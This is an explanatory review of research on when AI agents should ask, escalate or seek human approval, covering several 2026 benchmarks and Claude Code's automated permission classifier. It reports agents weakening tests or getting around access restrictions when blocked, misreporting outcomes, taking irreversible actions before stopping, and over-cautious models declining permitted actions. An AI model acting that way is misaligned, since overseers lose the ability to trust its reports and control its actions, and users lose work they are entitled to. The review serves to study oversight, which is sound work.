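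An approval request just before an irreversible action is well timed in a long task, because the agent has gathered most of its evidence and the officer can still prevent the harm. But the designer has to list such actions in advance. Lin and colleagues describe a cruder safeguard, *capability gating*, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations before the task begins. It can limit the worst outcomes even when the agent's confidence estimates are wrong.

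### When the agent is more skilled than the person

An agent may defer to a person because the person has greater skill, information the agent lacks, or the authority to decide. Deferral research deals mainly with the first two reasons and often combines them into one number, the person's chance of being right. These reasons need to be considered separately once the agent is better at the work than the person who oversees it.

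The officer's skill becomes a weaker reason to defer as agents improve. Suppose she would complete a task correctly 90% of the time, and a review is a tenth as bad as an error. At the end of the task, the agent should then defer to her skill only if its own chance of being right is below 80%. An agent that is right 97% of the time, and estimates this accurately, would rarely do so. Deferring might still help on the few tasks where the agent's chance is unusually low, provided those aren't also the ones she finds hardest.

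A person can also be better placed to act without being more skilled. In some of Li and colleagues' maze games, the person had the shorter route to the target even though they could see only the area around them. The equivalent in office work might be an officer who can visit an applicant's shop.

A user's private information can become more valuable as the agent improves. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and only the user knows which is right. A weak agent completes 60% of the tasks it understands. If it guesses the meaning, it succeeds 30% of the time, so the user's answer adds 30 percentage points. For an agent that completes 98% of the tasks it understands, the answer adds 49 points. Greater skill doesn't reveal what the user meant. Lin and colleagues point out that searching won't reveal it either, and that asking users about facts they may not know wastes their time.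 The agent therefore has to distinguish an ambiguous request from a gap in its own knowledge.

A person can have authority over a decision even when the agent is more likely to be right. A lender may require an officer to approve every offer because she is accountable for it, or a customer may have the right to decide whether to spend their own money. An agent that is 99.9% certain the officer would approve still doesn't have her approval. Shaikh's formula can't enforce this requirement, since it lets the agent continue whenever its chance of success is high enough. The designer has to add a rule requiring permission for certain actions, however confident the agent is. Li and colleagues warn against using their maze results to justify reducing people's decision-making authority where the consequences are serious.

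A less skilled person's approval can be valid as permission and still be a poor check for errors. If the officer can't follow 80 steps of the agent's reasoning, she may approve a bad offer because it looks plausible. But she doesn't have to be the better loan assessor to prevent the worst outcomes. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can eventually outperform its mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That proof assumes a limited number of possible situations, and an officer who approves an offer she doesn't understand may not always act safely, as the proof requires.

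## How well language-model agents choose when to escalate

The escalation rules for long tasks work only if the agent's estimates are good. Three 2026 studies tested how well existing agents choose when to escalate, each looking at a different skill. The first gave models a decision with a known chance of error and recorded whether they passed it to a person. The second removed facts from programming tasks and counted how many of the missing facts agents asked about. The third made tasks impossible to finish without outside help and measured how long agents kept trying.

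### Weighing the cost of a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, ranging from Mixtral 8x7B (2023) to two Qwen3.5 models (early 2026). Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking or a lender approved an application. In a second message, it chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

Most cases came with a statistical hint, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. Because the hint gave each case a known accuracy, the researchers could study how a model responds to risk separately from how well it judges its own ability.

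For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the share of cases it escalated to the accuracy given in the hint. The model's *implicit threshold* is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% escalation. For example, if the line shows a model escalating 80% of cases at an accuracy of 60% and 20% of cases at an accuracy of 90%, its implicit threshold is 75%. The model usually escalates below this threshold and usually acts above it.

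The last column of the table applies the cost threshold derived earlier. For each implicit threshold, it gives the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of an escalation at which that threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
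| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. The prompts behind these figures included no costs, so a low threshold wasn't a mistake in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without asking for one. A model's threshold didn't depend predictably on its size or developer.

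To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and used the same line to find the accuracy that matched the new escalation rate. In the example above, a model that escalates 40% of cases without a hint behaves as if its accuracy were 80%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of online comment. The method assumes that removing the hint doesn't itself make a model more or less cautious.

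DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
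| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with the stated costs alone, but it does some reasoning even at its lowest setting.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including film preferences, which were not in its training data.

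When the researchers removed the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually putting it between 75% and 85%. These guesses do no harm if a mistake costs 50 times as much as escalating, because the threshold is then 98% and the model escalates with any of them. At a cost ratio of 4, the guesses were close to the threshold, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to use an accuracy figure but not to produce one, and an agent rarely has anyone to supply that figure mid-task.

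### Noticing what is missing

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can decide whether to ask for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in their instructions. It used 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, with 1,131 deliberately planted gaps, usually three to five per task.

A necessary fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, such as the definition of "quick" in a request for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The agent can't find the answers in its files or reliably guess them, so it has to ask about every gap to complete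 the task.

Most gaps become visible only after an agent starts work. In the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

Another language model simulates the person. It compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns the missing fact if the question is about one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

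The main score, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that are about a planted gap, with *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which fill different gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy. An agent that fills the same four gaps with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80%.

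Ask-F1 gives a question that takes the user ten seconds to answer the same weight as one that takes an hour. It also weights every gap equally, which makes sense here because any single gap is enough to make the task fail. In ordinary work, though, a gap about the colour of a button matters less than one about an interest rate.

The models in the table date from early 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

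| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
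| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and built on wrong assumptions instead. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to count. On software tasks, every model asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that these models know so much about common programming practice that they fill gaps with the usual solution without recognising that anything is missing.

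Success is much lower than recall because one missed gap makes the whole task fail. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it will notice all four in only 14% of attempts. Missed questions may not explain the whole drop from full-information performance, because an agent that asks has to fit each answer into work it has already begun, while an agent with full information has every answer from the start.

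The paper gives only thin evidence for its claim that Claude is unusually likely, compared with other models, to recognise that it is stuck and submit an answer anyway. The researchers used a language model to sort failed attempts by cause, and one category covered agents that pursued the wrong goal or invented information. When Claude had no way to ask, it had 20 database failures in this category, and in 9 of them it submitted an answer despite clear evidence against the answer. When agents could ask, the figures were 8 of 20 for Claude, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini.

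### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned up to 1 point, equal to the fraction of gaps it had found, but nothing for completing the task.

Under this reward, an agent working on a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points for a question about a new gap. Asking therefore raises its expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant, which is a low threshold if a person has to answer.

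The *HiL Bench* experiment trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

| Test | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software, Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training on database tasks raised the share of database tasks solved from 11% to 24%, and training on software tasks raised the share of software tasks solved from 1% to 7%. With 30 test tasks, the software gain amounts to about two tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved results on the other. This is more interesting, because a model that had only memorised typical gaps in databases would not have become better at asking about software. But the gaps in both kinds of task were planted by the same method, so the test doesn't show that the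 skill would carry over to gaps that arise by accident.

*PACT* (2026), a project on robots that help people with everyday tasks, applies a penalty c to every question, including useful ones. The robot earns 1 for correctly going ahead without asking, 1 − c for a necessary question and −c for an unnecessary one. It loses 1 if it goes ahead when it should have asked. Asking therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance that the question is necessary exceeds (1 + c)/3. This threshold is 40% when c is 0.2 and 50% when c is 0.5, so a designer can make the robot ask less often for a busy user by raising c.

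### Results for newer models

Agents have since become much better at the HiL-Bench tasks. As of 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard showed Muse Wonder 1.0 solving 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solving 77.3% and Grok 4.7 solving 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both kinds of task in the paper, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But among leaderboard scores, the best model's is more than twice that of any of the four models in the original study. Some of that gain may come from developers training on the 200 public tasks.

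Language-model agents are still better at programming than at noticing missing information. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the instructions are complete. It scores 57.0% overall on HiL-Bench, which leaves information out and takes its software half from an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro. The difference is only a rough measure, because the two tests use different tasks and different software to run the agent.

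An overall success rate can also hide how well an agent asks for clarification. In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving digital tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks. Only 13 tasks required the agent to ask for clarification, and Opus succeeded on 11 of those and DeepSeek on 6.

Agents now have more trouble recognising when to ask the user a question than wording it. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for a user, rated nearly all the questions from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as specific and easy to answer, but the agents often failed to recognise that they needed to ask.

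Making an agent ask more often is not enough if it doesn't ask about the information it is missing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in agents that operate a web browser. A language model playing different kinds of user rewrote 74 tasks in each user's own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. Across nine models, agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions but 44.1% with the rewritten ones. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

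The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score went from 43.4% to 42.1% on the rewritten tasks. On tasks that involved taking an action with the original instructions, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered the unnecessary question by adding new conditions. Most of the lost points came from requirements the user had stated and the agent tried but failed to meet, and asking a question at the start would not have prevented those errors.

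### Recognising a blocked task

An agent that lacks a fact can continue once someone supplies it, but sometimes a fault in the working environment stops the agent whatever it knows. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench to test this second situation in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 software bugs that an agent could in principle fix and introduced faults into the environment. Eight models released in 2025 and 2026 made 19,371 attempts, each limited to 80 steps.

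Six of the twelve conditions require outside help. In one, only an administrator can change the files that the agent needs to edit. Three others block testing, but the agent can still write a fix and report it as untested. Two faults disappear if the agent tries again. In the last condition, the reported bug doesn't exist, and the agent should say so and change nothing. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up at the first error or never gave up.

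For each fault, the researchers defined the evidence an agent needs before it can reasonably conclude that it is blocked. With the protected files, the agent must have had an edit refused and either checked who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. A program then marks the step at which the agent has this evidence.

In the runs that required outside help, agents collected enough evidence 98.6% of the time, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used all 80 steps. The agents could have stopped honestly by ending the task and marking the result as unverified.

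Chen and colleagues next added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The agents gathered evidence just as quickly, but the average number of later calls fell to 17.5 and the share of runs that used all 80 steps fell to 6.7%. In a few runs, agents had tried to get around access restrictions or weaken the tests, always after they had sufficient evidence. The share of such runs fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Because the researchers introduced the tool and the instructions together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

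The effect varied greatly between models. The table covers only faults that required outside help. The last column gives the share of each model's handoff reports that another model rated sufficient for a person to act on.

| Model | Used all steps, no tool | Used all steps, with tool | Handed off, with tool | Report sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
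| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

The Qwen models rarely ran out of steps, but they usually stopped by marking the work as unverified instead of asking for help. A model can be good at recognising blocked tasks without being good at noticing missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol handed off more than 90% of the blocked tasks but scored only 32.3% on HiL-Bench, according to Scale Labs.

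The tool hardly helped when the right response was something other than a handoff. When the reported bug didn't exist, agents ended the task correctly in 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. When agents couldn't read the test files, they handed off or marked their fix as unverified in 12.1% of runs without it and 14.8% with it.

The tool also led to some premature handoffs. In one condition, the environment failed twice and then recovered. Ten of the 816 runs with the tool gave up on this fault without writing any code, and nine of them came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which otherwise had one of the best records.

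Chen and colleagues added a monitoring program for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which seldom used the tool. The program checks the agent's tool results for the same kinds of evidence, reminds the agent to consider what it can still do, and offers a partly completed report. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs with an accepted handoff rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each accepted handoff, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor had no clear effect on tasks without a fault. Its rules were written for particular faults, so an unanticipated fault would not trigger a reminder.

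Stopping late matters more when the agent's actions are irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a customer's flight, then found that the rebooking instructions were contradictory, and only then reported a problem. Its test has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

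### What a handoff report leaves out

With a good handoff report, the person who takes over doesn't have to read the whole log. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 handoff reports on four points: what was blocking the agent, what help it needed, how to tell when work could resume, and what progress it had made. Over 99% of the reports fully covered each of the first three. But 35.7% described progress only partly, leaving out, for example, which changes the agent had saved or whether it had tested them. Overall, 74.1% of the reports were sufficient for someone to act on, and nearly all the rest described progress incompletely.

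The form may be part of the cause. It had fields for the evidence, the attempted remedies and the help required, but no separate field for completed work. Adding one would be an easy improvement, and the researchers recommend prompting for this information.

The rating model, GPT-5.6 Terra, received only the task description and the report, so its ratings measure whether a report is complete, not whether it is true. It also gave its highest ratings to its own reports. The researchers hid the name of the model that wrote each report, but a model may still give higher ratings to writing in its own style.

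Other tests have found reports that were wrong rather than incomplete. In *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether programming agents can do the work of senior engineers, Claude Opus 5.5 opened a report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although it knew problems remained. In another task, it built a new system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, when the product already had that feature. It should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed. Among Li and colleagues' browser tasks that scored lower with a rewritten request, the agent's final message misdescribed the outcome in 45% of information searches and 26% of tasks that involved an action. A user who relies on that message may not discover that they should have taken over.

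### Simulated people and planted obstacles

Like most of the simulated helpers for robots, the simulated person in HiL-Bench answers at once and is never wrong about the missing fact. But a colleague might be more helpful when an agent's question is too broad, because a colleague can ask what the agent means, while the simulation only labels the question irrelevant. The simulation also rejects some good questions, recognising 91% of the relevant ones in a check against human judgments.

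Two studies of customer-service agents compared simulated users with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which used 451 people and 31 simulators, found that the simulators made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Neither study tested escalation, but their results make small differences between agents hard to trust when the users are simulated.

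Tests with planted obstacles also make agents need help far more often than they usually do. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites usage data in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often they should have escalated, but it suggests how much ordinary use differs from these tests.

A test in which every task needs help cannot show how often an agent asks for help with tasks that don't need it. Suppose an agent asks in 90% of the tasks that need help and 5% of those that don't. If 20 of 1,000 real tasks need help, it will ask in 18 of them and in 49 of the others, so almost three quarters of the tasks it interrupts will be ones it could have finished alone. HiL-Bench penalises irrelevant questions, but all of its tasks need help. ImpasseBench and the paired tasks in AgentAbstain are more informative here because they include tasks that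 the agent should simply complete.

HiL-Bench's planted gaps are also designed to be impossible to guess, so it excludes any gap that an experienced programmer would fill with a standard value, such as three retries after a failed connection. In practice, many gaps have a standard value, and the best choice is often to use it and mention it in the report. HiL-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can tell these gaps from the ones it has to ask about.

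A fixed test can even penalise an agent for escalating correctly. Some of Li and colleagues' simulated users asked to see a draft before the agent sent anything. When the agent stopped to show them one, the automatic check recorded a failure because the agent had not sent the message. Such stops account for 11.2% of the cases in which a rewritten request scored lower than the original. Developers who train agents to raise that score would therefore be training them to ignore the user's request for approval.

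## Questions and approvals when one person oversees many agents

In HiL-Bench, each agent had a simulated person to itself. A loan officer who oversees five agents can't answer them all at once, so an agent that asks her for something it could have looked up delays her answers to the other four. Waymo's remote operators faced a similar queue during the blackout, but the loan officer's agents can often keep working while they wait and may find the answer themselves.

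### Search, ask or carry on

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang model one person overseeing many agents. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact, such as whether the lender counts seasonal income. In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one step of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. After asking the person, an agent can keep searching, and it withdraws its question if it finds the fact before she answers.

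In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, questions and answers.

An agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let p be the chance that they do, and α the chance that a single search finds the fact if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

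p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

The denominator is the chance that the first k searches all fail, either because the fact isn't in the records or because the searches missed it. If p and α are both 50%, the chance of success falls from 25% on the first search to 17% on the second and 10% on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact.

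Suppose each period of delay adds a loss of 1, an answer adds 1 and a search adds 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent with no other work has sent its question, but the person is busy. A successful search would avoid the loss from the answer and from an average wait of two more periods, a total of 3. Another search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop searching after four failures.

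### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier. The table uses the same costs, plus 1 for sending a question. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the fact, and a single search now settles whether they do.

| Agent's situation | Expected cost if it searches first | Expected cost if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
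| One step of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If an agent has no other work, it should search for the answer before asking the person, because it would waste any time spent waiting for a reply. If it has another step to do, it should ask first, because it can do that step while the person answers. Searching first would use up a period and leave the step still to do. If the person turns out to be busy, the agent searches after all.

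The saving here is tiny, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Asking first is better only because the agent can withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, searching first would be better. Wang, Liu and Wang conclude that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

### Why the other agents matter

One way to share the person's time would be to give each waiting question a score, based on its own urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, and have her answer the highest first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and each agent can settle by one search whether the records hold its fact:

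- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of success.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person knows the answer.

| Tasks waiting | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B waiting, she should answer A first because it is urgent. Once C arrives, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting for her. If she answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer, and she can turn to C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each task alone can't rank them correctly in both cases.

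Finding the best plan exactly is practical only when there are few tasks. The researchers therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, then calculates how much each pair loses by sharing one person. Suppose two agents can only wait, their delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. PCP sums these added penalties to estimate the future penalty of each possible plan. The added penalties work much like the shadow price of the officers' time, but depend on which tasks are waiting.

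The researchers tested PCP on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent plans as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |

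PCP's costs were 18% to 31% below those of the three simple rules. But agents that planned well but ignored each other did nearly as well as PCP, so most of this reduction came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. Coordination mattered more in larger groups. PCP's cost reduction relative to those agents rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. Officers make mistakes, and an old file may describe a policy the lender has dropped, so the choice between asking and searching should also depend on which source is more reliable. In the model, agents also never proceed on a guess and fix the work later. PCP also needs an accurate estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers set this estimate 20 percentage points too low, PCP did slightly worse than agents that ignored each other.

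### Who decides what needs permission

An agent can search for a missing fact, but it usually can't get permission that way. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models recognise when they need permission. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

The core of the test is 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent would move a file to the trash in one version and delete it permanently in the other.

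Three computer science students labelled every scenario. They agreed unanimously on 79, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7. Each pair of students agreed in 74% to 80% of scenarios about whether the agent should act. They disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may do something useful that nobody requested, such as moving a meeting when the user only asked about conflicts. Most of the students would have let the agent act in 8 of 12 such cases, but the models almost never acted.

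Pochampally compared ten models with the majority label, where there was one. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Acted when the majority would not | Held back when the majority would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |

Which of these is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often actions need permission. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions need it. At these rates, Flash-Lite would wrongly take 10 of them and hold back unnecessarily 276 times, while Sol would wrongly take 27 and hold back unnecessarily 184 times. Flash-Lite is the better choice if acting without permission is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. Most real actions are more routine than these scenarios, so both models would probably interrupt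 less often.

Agreement with the students is also a weak sign of good judgment. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for risky words. It matched the majority more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

The models also asked for permission less often when they did the task themselves. On the same 48 scenarios, Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but ended only 4.2% of its attempts with a question when it had tools and chose its own action. Several things differed between the two tests, so the cause is unclear. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time, so a lender can avoid some of these errors by writing down which actions need approval.

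A simple "approve" button doesn't suit every request. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions from agents. In 120 of these, the agents asked only for permission, and they took the action 97.5% of the time. In the rest, they also asked about timing, offered alternatives or requested information, and a plain yes often left them unable to proceed.

### When people stop reading the requests

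The comparison between Flash-Lite and Sol assumes that the person reads the 276th request as carefully as the first. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

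Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

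### What automated review passes on

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with automated checks. The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without review. A second model, the classifier, checks riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files outside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

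If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. As a result, the user now gets a request when the agent can't find an acceptable way forward, instead of a stream of mostly routine commands.

In an early test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 recorded cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The students in DelegationBench disagreed about the same kind of question.

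In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect who used each one and for what.

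Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

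### How experienced users supervise an agent

Many users had already stopped approving each action before the default changed. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

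Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Another possible reason it mentions is that they give the agent harder tasks. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correction. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to continue alone.

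Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that neither comparison shows that the agent asked at the right moments.

### Approve every action, or step in when needed

The argument for requiring approval of every action is that an agent can't send a bad offer while the officer is busy with another agent. If she instead lets agents act and steps in when needed, she has to notice the problem in time, which becomes harder with each agent she oversees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have their own work to do while they check an agent's accuracy and try to foresee the consequences of its actions.

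The case against requiring approval for every action is that one person doesn't have time to review them all carefully, and hurried reviews catch too little. If five agents together take 1,000 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the officer would spend more than eight hours a day on approvals. She would probably speed up, and might then miss the few requests that matter.

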